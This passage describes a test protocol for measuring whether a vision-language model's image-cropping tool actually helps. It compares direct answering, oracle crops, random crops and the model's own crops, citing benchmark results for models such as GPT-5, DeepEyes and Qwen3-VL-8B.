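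Scale Labs' *VisualToolBench (VTB)* page attributes 70% to 82% of the failures it analysed to visual perception. It also reports that GPT-5's performance fell by 11% to 14% without tools, while Gemini-2.5-Pro's improved by 2.7%. GPT-5 scored higher than o3 despite making fewer tool calls (10,212 compared with 16,116).

The benchmark is a better measure of a complete system than of whether that system reads its crops. A task can involve searching, calculating and several image edits, so a lower score without tools doesn't show that the images mattered. The benchmark also includes only tasks that at least two of three leading models failed, so it is weak evidence of how often ordinary use requires tools.

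### A test protocol

A developer can check a cropping system with four runs over the same questions, keeping the model, the size of the first-pass image and the wording the same. A few hundred questions of the kind the system will face are enough for a first test, provided someone has marked the evidence in each picture.

1. **Direct answering.** Send the whole image and remove the tool from the instructions. The tool's description has to go too, because a model can lose a right answer when a tool is available even if it never uses it, a loss that Ma and colleagues count separately.
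2. **Oracle crop.** Send the whole image with an enlarged crop of the marked region, and no tool.
3. **Random crops.** Leave the tool on, but answer each request with a crop of the same size from a part of the picture that doesn't contain the evidence. Force an answer at the call limit, and record how often the model reaches it.
4. **Own crops.** Run the system normally.

The differences between the runs mean the following.

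| Gap | What it measures | What a small gap suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle crop minus direct answering | How much a correct close-up helps this model on these questions | The questions don't need a crop, or the model can't use one |
| Own crops minus direct answering | What the tool adds in practice | The tool may not be worth its tokens |
| Oracle crop minus own crops | What the system loses by choosing crops badly or not at all | A better planner won't help much |
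| Own crops minus random crops | How far the answers depend on what the crops show | The model is answering from its first view |
| 100% minus oracle crop | Errors that remain when the evidence is in plain view | The reader is doing its job |

No single accuracy gap is conclusive. If replacing the model's crops with random ones doesn't lower accuracy, the model may be ignoring its crops, or the questions may be too easy to need them. Testing with the oracle crop usually distinguishes these cases. If the oracle crop raises accuracy well above direct answering, close-ups help and the model is failing to request or read them.

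If random crops lower a model's score far below what it gets by answering directly, as they did for Mini-o3, bad crops are misleading the model. A developer could then limit the number of crop requests or keep the direct answer as a fallback.

*Learning to Focus and Precise Cropping* reports score gaps that call for different fixes in two models. With the smaller first pass, CoF-sft scored 11 points higher with oracle crops than with its own, so it needs a better way of choosing regions. DeepEyes scored only 1.6 points higher with oracle crops and 1.1 points lower with noise, so better boxes would help it little until it learns to use what the crops show.

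Every run uses the same questions, so the developer should count the changed answers as well as compare the averages. Suppose the system's own crops fix 40 answers out of 300 and spoil 16. The net gain is 24 questions, or 8 percentage points, while chance would typically produce a difference of about 7 questions (the square root of the 56 changed answers). If the crops fix 20 and spoil 14, the net gain of 6 is about what chance would produce. Repeating each run also helps, because scores can vary between runs. Across three runs with random crops, Qwen3-VL-8B's score on V* ranged from 28.8% to 36.1%.

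All four runs are possible with a commercial model if the developer supplies the zoom tool, because the developer's program then decides which image to return. If the provider runs the cropping code on its own servers, the random-crop run is usually impossible. The other three runs still show whether crops help and how much better the crops could be, but not whether the model's answers depend on them.
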